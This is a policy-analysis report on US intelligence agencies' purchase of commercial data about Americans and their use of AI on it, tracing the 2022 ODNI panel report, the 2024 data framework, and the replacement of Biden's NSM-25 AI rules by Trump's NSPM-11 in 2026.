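# How US National-Security Officials Defend Executive Rules over Statutes for AI Analysis of Americans' Data

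## Purchased data and the panel report declassified in 2023

US intelligence and defense agencies buy large amounts of data about Americans from private companies and increasingly analyze it with artificial intelligence. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations have preferred executive self-regulation, in which the executive branch writes, interprets and enforces the limits on that analysis and can withdraw them. Critics in Congress and in civil-liberties groups want a statutory bar, a prohibition enacted by Congress that agencies cannot waive or repeal on their own.

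Both camps draw on a report that a panel of outside advisers gave the Director of National Intelligence in January 2022. The director's office (ODNI) coordinates the 18 organizations of the US intelligence community, including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and parts of the FBI and the Defense Department. The report became public in June 2023, with many passages blacked out.

### What the agencies buy

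Officials use the term commercially available information (CAI) for data, such as phone location records, that government agencies and anyone else can buy from data brokers and other companies. The panel that advised ODNI (2022) included both single purchases and subscriptions, whether an agency copies the data into its own systems or only searches it under license. It excluded stolen data, records that agencies obtain by warrant or subpoena, and products that companies sell only to governments.

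The sellers include Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis, Oracle and Acxiom. LexisNexis advertised more than 84 billion records. Some of the data comes from traditional sources, such as property deeds and court files. Much of the rest comes from loyalty cards, web cookies, online ad auctions, and code in phone apps that collects data from the device. Brokers rarely deal with the people they keep records on, so most of those people do not know the records exist.

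One such record usually reveals little until software joins it to others. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that older platforms match datasets through a shared identifier, such as a name or telephone number. An analyst can then use the joined records to work out a person's pattern of life, meaning their routines, movements and contacts. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need less preparation because they can take in unsorted reports and posts. They can also sometimes identify a writer from style and subject when the text contains no identifier.

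In 2019, The New York Times showed how little effort even the older method takes. The newspaper obtained more than 50 billion location readings from the phones of over 12 million people. Using public information, its reporters began matching names to phones within minutes. They could track President Trump through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail.

The panel retold that case but said little about AI. It noted that both people and machines review purchased data, and that agencies may use the data to train AI models. It finished its report ten months before the release of ChatGPT, so its warnings are based on weaker tools than agencies have now.

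### The law that applies to a purchase

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, sets the basic rules for US intelligence activities. It allows an agency to collect information about "US persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the agency's head and the attorney general establish. Those procedures must permit the collection of publicly available information. The CIA's and the Defense Department's guidelines define that term to include whatever the public can get "by subscription or purchase", so location data from millions of phones counts as publicly available if it is sold to the public.

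Every collection still needs an authorized purpose, and the CIA may not collect information on Americans solely to monitor their speech or their exercise of other constitutional rights. But the CIA must also prefer the least intrusive technique that will work, and its guidelines rank public information among the least intrusive. The Defense Department's manual bars its intelligence units from collecting more about Americans than is reasonably necessary, but exempts public information. The panel concluded that the rules "essentially encouraged" agencies to choose CAI over other sources, even though a huge purchased dataset might invade privacy more than surveillance of a single suspect.

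The main limit is a test of "volume, proportion, and sensitivity". If a dataset contains a lot of sensitive information about Americans, a senior defense official must decide whether to authorize its collection and whether to add safeguards. The test covers public information too. The panel thought the test was sound but general, since agencies have wide discretion over when it applies and what it requires.

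The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires police to get a warrant before they search for evidence. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that customers who give information to a bank or a phone company take the risk that the company will pass it on, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. Two later rulings narrowed that doctrine for phone location data, and Justice Elena Kagan described both in her majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

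In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they access seven days of cell-site records, a wireless carrier's log of the places where a phone has connected to its network. The Court did not decide whether accessing records for a shorter period is also a search.

*Chatrie*, decided on June 29, 2026, addressed whether police access to a short period of phone location data is a search. Police looking for the robber of a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google produce location data for phones near the scene, and obtained three names. Google recorded a phone's location about 720 times a day and could place it within about 20 meters. The Court held that access to such records is a search however short the period, even though a company holds them. It rejected the government's argument that two hours of data revealed too little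 to count as a search. It left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was sufficient.

In both cases the police compelled a company to hand over data. Neither ruling decided whether an agency needs a warrant to buy the same data, and no court has squarely answered that question, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026). Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the reasoning in *Chatrie* provides a basis for a warrant requirement. They also expect litigation to take years, partly because agencies keep their purchases secret, which makes them hard to challenge.

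The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, had already told Congress in January 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* to require a warrant for purchased data. ODNI was more cautious about data that agencies collect under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It committed the agencies in writing to use the act's provisions that require probable cause whenever they collect persistent location data. The panel interpreted this commitment as a precaution in case *Carpenter* applied to intelligence work.

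### What the panel found

Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, commissioned the report because the volume of data on sale was growing. She gave the panel, drawn from ODNI's Senior Advisory Group, 90 days to describe how agencies use commercially available information (CAI), consider existing privacy protections, and advise the intelligence community on how to collect and use such data. The panel was not to attempt an independent legal analysis. It delivered the report on January 27, 2022.

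Two requests led to the report's release. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, had filed a freedom-of-information request, and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had separately asked Haines to release whatever was unclassified. EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023) dates the release to June 9, 2023.

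The panel had no doubts about the value of CAI. Agencies told its members that without CAI they would be at a significant disadvantage against foreign rivals, and that buying data can replace riskier clandestine collection. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, made the same point in an interview that The Record quoted, saying that some of what is for sale would be kept in a safe if spies had gathered it.

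The panel was confident of this, but the public evidence is thin. When its members asked for unclassified examples, they received two. In one, NSA analysts combined commercial and intercepted data to trace a hacking operation and found 49 more internet addresses connected with it. The other concerned how disasters and disease cause whole populations to move. Neither seems to depend on detailed records about individual Americans, which are the subject of the dispute. A practice at the Department of Homeland Security is more relevant. Its intelligence analysts use CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database, to establish the identity of a person of interest, and they told the panel that this lowers the risk of misidentification. The panel urged the agencies to publish more examples because it thought they would inform the policy debate.

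The panel's report describes the dangers in much more detail. Purchased data can expose a person's health, religion, sexual life, politics and friendships. An agency could use phone records to identify everyone who attended a protest. Officials have used other intelligence systems to spy on romantic partners, and the panel saw no reason why CAI couldn't be abused in the same way, or used for blackmail and stalking. More broadly, the panel observed that no government could have ordered billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet phones and connected cars have had that effect without any order. Unfettered access to the resulting data, it warned, might increase state power beyond "our constitutional traditions".

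The panel thought this invalidated the assumption behind the rules. When Reagan signed the order, Americans understood that the phone book and the newspaper were public, and they could ask for an unlisted number. Few people now understand what data about them is for sale, and even fewer can avoid it. The panel therefore thought it insufficient, as a matter of policy, to treat purchased data simply as public information.

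The agencies did not know what data they had, which was the panel's most awkward finding for them. ODNI had tried to survey purchases across the intelligence community at the start of 2021 but did not get comprehensive or reliable answers. The panel settled for samples and conceded that its report did not rest on "anything approaching a complete survey". Agencies also receive some data with no purchase on record, because another agency or a foreign government passes it along or a contractor uses it while providing a service.

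Agencies' practices also varied more than the panel thought wise. Almost all the purchasing procedures it reviewed covered operations and counterintelligence in more depth than privacy. Some agencies did not count anonymized data as information about Americans, arguing that they could not or did not intend to re-identify anyone. The panel called that reading "unacceptably narrow", with the Times experiment in mind.

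Some agencies handled purchased data better. DIA received phone location data from around the world, separated out the American part, and let its staff search that part only with the approval of its lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leadership. It had given permission five times in two and a half years. That is a real restraint if the figure, which comes from DIA, is right, but DIA could have loosened the procedure at any time. The panel judged another agency's procedures the most mature it had seen, but censors redacted that agency's name and nearly everything about its rules, so outsiders cannot learn much from the strongest evidence for self-regulation.

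### What it recommended, and to whom

The panel made three recommendations. Agencies should first catalog the CAI they acquire, using contracts, audits of data moving through their systems, and the sources analysts cite. They should then use that catalog to write common standards for each purchase, covering what problem the data solves, whether something less intrusive would do, how to keep copies of searches for audit, and when to reconsider a contract that would otherwise renew automatically. They should also write more precise guidance on sensitive data. Privacy staff would assess a dataset before the agency acquired it, or at least before anyone analyzed it, and the most sensitive purchases might need the approval of the agency's head.

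The panel suggested that agencies consider having sellers remove Americans' data before delivery. But US intelligence is probably the only customer that would ask for this, so the request could expose an agency that wanted to conceal its identity.

All of this is advice on better internal rules, and officials can fairly cite it as such, but it does not support the claim that internal rules are enough. Haines had asked for recommendations to the intelligence community, so a proposal for a statute would have fallen outside the panel's assignment. The panel took no view on any particular bill, but it volunteered that "legislation could address policy concerns" with the existing rules. Officials can also cite the panel's statement that CAI should not be "categorically off-limits". A law requiring a warrant for location data would be consistent with that statement, because it would leave most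 CAI available for agencies to buy.

Senator Ron Wyden responded to the findings in a statement, saying that existing policies had failed and that ODNI did not even know which agencies were buying Americans' data. The second claim goes a little further than the panel, which complained of insufficient visibility but listed contracts at several named agencies. Wyden called for both stronger executive oversight and legislation.

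In EPIC's fuller reply, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, Baumohl (2023) pointed out that the panel's report excluded data sold only to governments, such as the AT&T phone records that the CIA reportedly paid more than $10 million a year to have searched. Baumohl welcomed the recommendations but stressed that they were not binding, and wanted Congress to ban the purchase of location and internet records that the Fourth Amendment protects. The charge that agencies buy data with no safeguards is too strong, given DIA's approval process. Baumohl's best evidence against relying on internal procedure is that agencies regularly skip or delay the privacy impact assessments they must complete before starting a program. That evidence also weakens the case for relying on statutes, because Congress required those assessments in a 2002 statute.

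Haines responded on June 14 in ODNI's *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023). She called the report thorough, said her office was working to implement the recommendations, and promised to publish as much of the resulting framework as possible. She did not mention legislation. ODNI released the framework in May 2024 and, in an accompanying statement, cited the panel's report as a foundation for the new rules (ODNI, 2024).

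## The intelligence community's 2024 rules for purchased data

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) sets a common policy on purchased data (CAI). ODNI told the agencies to adopt it by August 2024. The framework supplements the procedures that each agency already had under Executive Order 12333, and an agency must follow its own procedures where they are stricter. Nine general principles apply to all CAI, but most of the framework concerns sensitive CAI, which is data that an agency judges revealing enough about Americans to need extra safeguards.

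The framework covers more data than the panel's report did. Its definition of CAI includes data that companies sell only to governments, which Baumohl had criticized the panel for leaving out.

To see how the procedure works, suppose an agency wants to buy a year of phone location records that a broker gathered from apps around the world, including apps on some phones in the United States.

### From proposal to approval

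The agency can start with a limited sample. The rules for sensitive commercially available information (CAI) do not apply to the sample if staff use it only to decide whether to buy the full dataset.

Staff must then show that the data would support "an authorized mission or administrative need or function". This requirement is easy to meet, since most intelligence agencies could connect phone locations abroad to their mission. The agency's own lawyers decide whether it has the legal authority to buy the data.

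The agency also applies the sensitivity test. Data can be sensitive CAI only if the agency pays for it, or gets for free something that the company would normally charge for. The agency must also know or reasonably expect that the data contains enough information about Americans, and the amount that counts as enough depends on the kind of information:

- For personally identifiable information about US persons, meaning anything that can identify someone alone or in combination with other data, the threshold is "a substantial volume".
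- For more revealing data, the threshold is anything "greater than de minimis", a lawyers' term for an amount too small to matter. This covers race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation, gender identity, health, genetics and finances, if the agency could trace the data to a particular American. It also covers activities that "over an extended period of time establish a pattern of life", reveal a person's affiliations, help predict what they will do, or show them exercising rights such as free speech and assembly.

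ODNI attached no number to either threshold, so two agencies could disagree about the same dataset. The year of location records would almost certainly qualify, because it shows someone's pattern of life. Records from one afternoon at a protest are a harder case. They would show people exercising their right to assemble, but an agency could read "over an extended period of time" as applying to the whole list of activities and conclude that an afternoon is too short. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about short periods in *Chatrie*, though that case involved compelled data.

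The test fixes one problem the panel had found. Data counts as traceable if the agency could identify someone by "correlating the dataset with other available information", so an agency can no longer treat phone records as anonymous just because they contain no names.

Some data is exempt regardless of what it reveals. Published works and public records are never sensitive CAI, even when an agency pays for a subscription. Data for research and development is also exempt if the agency notifies ODNI beforehand, has a review board oversee the work, and uses the data for nothing else. ODNI did not define research and development, so an agency could plausibly buy data to train or test an AI model under this exemption.

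Before an agency buys sensitive data, its staff must assess the risks. They consider the threat to privacy, whether the data would still be useful with Americans' details filtered or masked, where the broker got it, how accurate it is, and whether the broker could learn anything from the agency's searches. The agency then decides whether the value of the data "likely outweighs" the risks it cannot reasonably reduce. It may reuse another agency's assessment of the same data.

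The head of the agency must approve the purchase but can delegate that power in writing to an official of "the appropriate level of seniority", which ODNI did not define. Privacy officials take part only as far as "operational security considerations" allow. In "exigent circumstances", which ODNI also did not define, the agency can buy the data first and complete these steps promptly afterwards.

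### From storage to deletion

The agency must keep the location records in a secure system that it can audit "as practicable". It then evaluates whether its existing safeguards are adequate for this dataset. If they are not, it must add one or more enhanced safeguards, and the framework offers examples:

- limiting which staff can open the data;
- auditing searches and keeping them narrow;
- requiring written justification and a senior official's approval before a search for a known American, or one likely to return information about many Americans;
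- requiring a senior official's approval for data mining;
- restricting how staff share the results;
- masking Americans' details until someone approves their release;
- deleting Americans' information from search results unless it may relate to the purpose of the search;
- "additional protective measures or training".

An agency that needs an enhanced safeguard can choose any one item on this list, or something else, so on a literal reading a training course would be enough. DIA already required high-level approval for searches of its American location data, which was the best practice the panel could describe in public, but ODNI made that approval only an option for agencies.

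The agency's head or a delegate approves the safeguards. At this stage the head must consult privacy officials and lawyers, with no exception for operational security.

The agency must periodically review whether to keep the records and whether the safeguards are still adequate, but it decides how often. It also needs a plan for managing the data until disposal. The framework sets no deletion deadline, so the agency could keep the location records for many years if it found a use for them at each review. If it shares the records with another intelligence agency, the recipient must apply appropriate safeguards, which can differ from the original ones. The recipient does not seem to need a new purchase approval, because the definition of "collection" excludes data that another intelligence agency lawfully provides.

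Throughout the process, the agency must document the purpose, source and volume of the data, the officials who approved it, the safeguards, and any sharing of raw data with other agencies or foreign partners. It sends this documentation to ODNI every year. ODNI must keep Congress informed and publish a report every two years. Each of these duties has an exception for disclosures that would endanger intelligence sources and methods.

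### AI analysis of data that an agency already holds

The framework does not mention AI, even though AI was part of ODNI's explanation for writing it. ODNI's *Statement on the Intelligence Community’s Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* warned that adversaries could use AI to exploit data in new ways. It added that large amounts of seemingly harmless data, combined with sophisticated analytic tools, could raise significant privacy concerns.

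Some of the rules apply to AI indirectly, because the general principles govern how agencies "process" CAI and the definition of that word includes any use. An agency may not run AI on purchased data to disadvantage people because of their race, religion, gender or sexual orientation. It also may not process the data to take adverse action against someone "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. The word "solely" weakens that protection, since an official who can point to a second reason has not broken the rule.

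The optional approval for data mining comes closest to a rule about AI analysis. ODNI took its definition of data mining from a federal reporting statute, which covers searches for patterns that suggest terrorist or criminal activity and excludes searches that start from a particular person. If an analyst gave an AI model someone's name and asked for that person's pattern of life, the request would not count as data mining. The optional approval for searches about known Americans could cover it, but only at an agency that had adopted that approval.

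The bigger gap is that the agency's head approves the acquisition of data, but the framework doesn't require a second approval when the agency gets a more powerful tool. If the agency bought its location records in 2024 and two years later acquired a language model that could match them with social media posts, its staff could do far more with the same records without going back to the head of the agency.

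Two provisions might still lead the agency to reconsider. It must have a process for periodically reviewing "any new uses of CAI", though it decides what that process involves. It must also redo its risk assessment if it learns something about the data that would have materially changed the original one. A privacy officer could argue that learning that a model can identify people in the records meets that condition. A colleague could reply that the agency has learned something about the model, not the data. The text supports either reading, and the agency would choose between them.

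### ODNI's reasons and the Brennan Center's objections

ODNI wanted a common baseline in response to the panel's finding that practices varied too much. Above that baseline, it wanted each agency to have "flexibility to experiment" with procedures that suited its work. This is reasonable up to a point, since an agency that buys satellite images faces different risks from one that buys phone records.

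ODNI preferred a general test to fixed categories because, it argued, sensitive and non-sensitive data are hard to separate by category while the types of data and the methods of analyzing it are changing so quickly. AI strengthens that argument because it can reveal sensitive information in a dataset that looked harmless when the agency bought it.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, objected in Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* that the definition of sensitive CAI does not name location data, biometric data, web browsing history, or communications metadata (records of who contacted whom). Catch-all phrases such as "pattern of life" should cover them, but each agency decides whether they do. ODNI's argument about categories does not answer this objection, because the definition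 already names health, religion and finances, and ODNI could have added location to that list while keeping the catch-all phrases for unforeseen data.

However, the objection is slightly overstated for location data. Elsewhere, the framework defines personally identifiable information to include a phone's location over an extended period if other data could identify the phone's user, so a substantial volume of such records about Americans is sensitive CAI. The framework has no equivalent provision for browsing history or communications metadata.

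The Brennan Center's second main complaint was that the agencies judge themselves, and the framework's text supports this. The agency that wants the data decides whether it is sensitive, whether its value outweighs the risks, and which safeguards to apply. ODNI has one modest check, which requires an agency to explain why it treats data as non-sensitive if it knows that another agency classified similar data as sensitive. But that check doesn't apply when all the agencies make the same lenient choice, and the framework gives ODNI no explicit power to reverse a decision.

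Just Security overstated the agencies' freedom on two smaller points. The article called the emergency exception a waiver, but an agency that uses it must still complete the steps once it has bought the data. The article also warned that agencies could bypass their lawyers for security reasons, but they can exclude lawyers only from the wider discussion of a purchase. A lawyer must always decide whether the agency has the authority to make it.

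The Brennan Center's most basic objection would apply even if every agency followed the rules. The framework puts no category of data off-limits, not even data that the government would need a warrant to demand from a company. The Brennan Center argued that, for such data, Congress and the courts have already weighed privacy against the government's needs, and agencies should not substitute their own balancing test. It therefore did not see the framework as a replacement for legislation, such as a 2024 bill to ban some purchases.

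ODNI answered concerns about accountability by pointing to the framework's publication, which it said would let Americans "make informed judgments" and "hold us accountable". The Brennan Center was able to critique the rules because they were public. But outsiders cannot examine a particular purchase, because the risk assessments and approvals stay inside the government. For information about purchases, they depend on the reports that ODNI promised. The Brennan Center considered the reporting rules one of the framework's more promising parts.

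### Is the policy still in force?

Haines replaced the May framework with a formal policy memorandum, ICPM 2024-504-01. She probably signed it in the last weeks of 2024, since it cites a directive of October 25 and has a 2024 number. ODNI's reissued *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* has the same sensitivity test, optional safeguards and exceptions, and its main changes concern oversight. Agencies now report to a team led by the intelligence community's head of open-source intelligence. The team includes ODNI's civil-liberties officer and general counsel and can request more documentation. ODNI must also report to Congress every year, whereas the May version only vaguely required it to keep Congress informed.

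The policy stayed in place after the change of administration. An online policy tracker's entry, *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, records a technical amendment dated February 6, 2025, less than three weeks after President Trump took office. The word "technical" suggests minor corrections, but some safeguards may still have changed.

In May 2025, The Intercept (2025) reported, citing contract documents, that ODNI was planning a single portal through which agencies could use purchased data, including phone locations taken from mobile ads. A shared portal could make purchases easier to track, which the panel had wanted. It could also make each risk assessment matter more, because agencies may rely on one another's assessments.

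By March 2026, ODNI's *Policies* page carried a notice that intelligence community policies were "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction". The notice was general, and the page still listed the memorandum. In June, NSPM-11 separately ordered agencies to update their AI policies. It is unclear whether ODNI has finished its review or whether the review will change the rules on purchased data.

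The policy appears to remain in force. In late November 2026, the Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information* page still described the framework in the present tense as the common baseline for all the agencies, but it listed the May 2024 version, which the memorandum had replaced.

ODNI has also produced the first public report it promised, declassifying it on September 15, 2026. That was 28 months after the framework came out but less than two years after the reissue, so whether the report was late depends on which date is used. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman 2026) described the report as short but noted that it contained new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, along with some of their uses and spending. This is a point in favor of executive self-regulation, since the Trump administration kept a commitment its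 predecessor had made. Sherman's main concern was that federal law enforcement agencies outside the intelligence community disclose much less, and the article called on Congress to require transparency from them.

As of September 9, 2026, the policy tracker could not verify that ODNI had delivered any of the annual reports to Congress, though lawmakers may have received classified ones. The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2026 contained a section titled "Report on sensitive commercially available information", according to Bill Sponsor. If Congress enacted a reporting duty, ODNI could not remove it by revising its own policy.

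It is also unclear whether every agency has put the rules into practice. ODNI said in May 2024 that all of them were working on it. Each agency must give ODNI a copy of its procedures, but the framework does not expressly require it to publish them. Unless an agency publishes them, outsiders cannot check how much data it considers "substantial", or whether its staff need approval before they run an AI model on records it already holds.

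## The 2024 AI memorandum and its replacement in 2026

The rules on purchased data mostly govern how agencies acquire and store it. In October 2024, Biden administration officials issued separate rules on how agencies use AI, including on data they already hold. President Trump rescinded those rules in June 2026 and ordered officials to write new ones.

President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), on October 24, 2024. Much of it concerns the country's lead in AI, with orders on attracting foreign engineers, building computing facilities and protecting AI companies from spies. The detailed limits on agencies' own use of AI are in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, or 2024 AI framework. The framework covered AI in national security systems, roughly the computer systems agencies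 use for intelligence, military command and classified work. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had left those systems out of its AI rules for civilian agencies, explaining that the legal authorities behind the rules made it inappropriate to include them (OMB, 2024).

Biden officials argued that clear rules would let agencies adopt AI faster. An official who doesn't know whether a tool is allowed, or whether it works, has good reason to avoid it. NSM-25 warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if the government did not act with "responsible speed", and the AI framework called for systems that staff could use with "trust and confidence". The argument is plausible but hard to check, because the rules lasted less than 20 months and agencies reported most of what they did under them to the White House rather than the public.

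### What the 2024 rules prohibited

Several of the prohibitions concern data about people. Agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people "based solely on their exercise of rights" such as free speech and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits;
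- infer someone's emotional state from data about them, except for "a lawful and justified reason";
- infer someone's religion, race, politics or sexual orientation "relying solely on biometrics data", such as a face scan;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of that.

The qualifiers narrow this list greatly. "Solely" left the same loophole as in the CAI framework: an agency could track a protester if it had a second reason, such as a suspicion of violence. The word is defensible because without it an agency might have had to ignore someone who was planning an attack at political meetings. But the framework did not specify how strong the second reason had to be or who should check it.

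The prohibition on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress speech made no new conduct illegal. It did add internal consequences, because privacy officers were expected to report misuse of AI to agency leaders. But if the law was unsettled, as it is for purchased location data, the agency's lawyers could decide that a use was lawful, and the prohibition would not apply.

The biometrics rule had the largest gap for purchased data. Location records that place a phone at a mosque every Friday reveal its owner's probable religion, but they are not biometrics. An agency could therefore have used a language model to infer the religion of everyone in a location dataset without breaking that rule, although other rules limited what it could do with the results.

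### High-impact uses and their safeguards

The framework allowed high-impact uses only with extra safeguards. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create significant risks to privacy, civil liberties or several other interests. Agencies also had to presume that certain listed uses were high-impact, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other national security threat, if the label could affect their liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights. Other listed uses were tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis. For activities that took place in the United States or affected Americans, the list also included examples from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency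 Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the civilian rules of the time.

Before a high-impact use, an agency had to write an assessment of its purpose, benefits and risks, including the quality of the data and whether it came from a reliable source. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to go ahead. It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against their trusting it too much, and make named people accountable for decisions. Someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system "to the extent practicable", and the agency had to keep monitoring it after deployment.

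These requirements partly filled the gap the CAI framework left for new tools used on old data. Under the AI framework, an agency had to review every existing or planned use of AI to determine whether it was high-impact. A new language model for searching old location records would have triggered that review, though the agency itself would have decided the outcome.

Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who could waive any of the minimum safeguards, but not the prohibitions, for a particular system. A waiver could last up to a year, and the officer could renew it. The officer first had to consult privacy officials or other relevant officials and find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy or safety, seriously damage national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The last ground is broad, but the officer could not delegate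 the power to grant waivers and had to report each one to the president's national security adviser within three days. The Defense Department and ODNI had to publish the number of waivers every year.

A governance board of senior officials, including lawyers and privacy staff, oversaw each agency's AI. The chief AI officer, or someone the officer chose, chaired the board. That officer was responsible both for removing barriers to AI and for enforcing the limits on it, duties that can conflict when a safeguard delays a system the agency wants.

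Each year, agencies also had to send the national security adviser a list of their high-impact AI uses, with the risks of each and any waivers. They did not have to publish the list. Privacy officers had to write a yearly report on their oversight of AI and release as much of it as secrecy allowed.

Agencies had until April 2025, 180 days, to begin following the safeguards. Trump took office three months before that deadline, so his administration became responsible for applying most of the rules. It could also change them without Congress, because the framework allowed amendments through a committee of the National Security Council.

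### What Trump put in its place

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced AI models without delay. Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers where possible. Assurance requires reliable, controllable systems that no company can disable or materially change without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, a provision that followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the four pillars would probably become contract requirements.

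The fourth pillar, accountability, contains the limits that matter most for Americans' data. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for ensuring compliance "at every level of command".

NSPM-11 defines "steerability" and "chain of command" but not "surveillance" or "unauthorized". The word "unlawful" again adds no new legal limit, but "unauthorized" may add something, because a legal search could still lack an approval that the agency's own rules require. An official who skipped that approval would arguably violate the memorandum. But the executive branch writes those rules and grants those approvals, so it can authorize a search that it would otherwise have to forbid.

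Trump also rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". He did not name the AI framework, but it was written to carry out a section of NSM-25, so the phrase almost certainly covers it. The phrase could also cover guidance that individual departments wrote under that section, but it probably does not cover the CAI framework, which ODNI first issued five months before NSM-25.

The rescission took effect at once. Trump gave officials 90 days to issue both a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex on sensitive matters. Agencies must then revise their own rules to match and review them every year. Until officials issued the new policy, agencies had no government-wide replacement for the old list of prohibited and high-impact uses, though the Constitution, statutes and older intelligence rules still applied.

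In NSPM-11, Trump justified the change by blaming earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for relying too heavily on single vendors. Rivals, he said, were meanwhile using AI with little regard for civil liberties. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, added that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". It did not list any, although the old framework told chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in how agencies governed AI.

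Neither document identifies a useful system that the 2024 rules delayed or blocked. The fact sheet even includes some evidence against the complaint. It praises agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on classified networks, which the Pentagon announced in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force. The Pentagon might have moved faster without NSM-25, but the rules did not prevent a large expansion or tie the department to one supplier.

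### One search under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency has lawfully bought a year of phone location records and applied the CAI framework's sensitivity test to them. If an analyst then asks a language model which phones were at a protest one afternoon and where those phones usually are overnight, the answer amounts to a list of protesters' homes.

The 2024 AI framework prohibited the search if the analyst only wanted to know who had protested, because that would have been tracking people based solely on their exercise of the right to assemble. No chief AI officer could waive this prohibition.

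If someone at the protest had thrown a firebomb and the analyst had wanted to find that person, the text does not make clear whether the prohibition would have applied. The agency could have said that it did not, because the search had a second purpose, even though nearly everyone on the list had done nothing except protest. A privacy officer could have answered that the rule protected individuals, and that the agency had no reason besides the protest to track most of the people on the list.

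The second purpose could also be much vaguer than a firebombing. NOTUS's *Trump’s Directive on ‘Organized Political Violence’ Could Lead to Increased Surveillance* describes a directive linking political violence to "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and other views. An agency might cite that link to justify examining a protest against capitalism. Experts told NOTUS that the directive blurred the line between protected speech and violence.

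If the 2024 prohibition did not apply, the agency had to decide whether the search was high-impact. Labeling someone on the list as a security threat would usually have made the search high-impact. If the list only gave investigators leads to check, the agency could have argued that the AI's output was not "a principal basis" for any decision. A high-impact search needed the risk assessment, testing, human oversight and an entry in the annual inventory. Those requirements applied to a type of use rather than each query, so once an agency had assessed its model for searching location records, the protest search might have needed no further review.

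Under NSPM-11, the analyst's lawyers would start with the ban on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance, but they would need other rules to determine what it covers. Making a list of protesters is not censorship in the ordinary sense, though it could deter people from future protests. How the Fourth Amendment applies to purchased data is unsettled. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but has an exception for authorized law enforcement. If the analyst works at the CIA, the agency's own limit on monitoring Americans' speech could also apply.

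A search meant only to identify protesters might still be forbidden, but that would depend on the agency and how its lawyers read older rules. The CAI framework is a weaker substitute for the lost prohibition because its rule on constitutional rights covers only adverse action. The AI framework barred tracking people solely for exercising those rights, even if no adverse action followed.

For the firebomb search, the main loss is procedural. NSPM-11 does not itself require a privacy assessment, an inventory entry or a report to the White House. It requires testing for security and functionality. That testing should expose a model that puts phones in the wrong place, but a model that locates them accurately can be just as intrusive.

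A protester who learned of the search could not have sued to enforce either document, because both state that they create no rights enforceable in court.

### How experts judged the change

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, saw "more continuity than change" beneath the White House's rhetoric. The requirement that humans remain responsible for military AI matches what experts from both parties have long recommended, and an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was already expected.

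That is a reasonable judgment about weapons and command. It is much less convincing for data about Americans, where NSPM-11 removed the specific prohibitions and safeguards and left their replacement to a later policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. Horowitz worried instead that the administration might not follow its own text. Accountability within the executive branch works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. Horowitz doubted that this White House did, and wanted Congress to keep paying close attention.

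Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, was more favorable. Nguyen rejected the idea that NSPM-11 is deregulation, arguing that it requires speed and safeguards together. The government depends on AI that it cannot build itself, so it needs its own ways to test and control what it buys. Rocco also welcomed the memorandum in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

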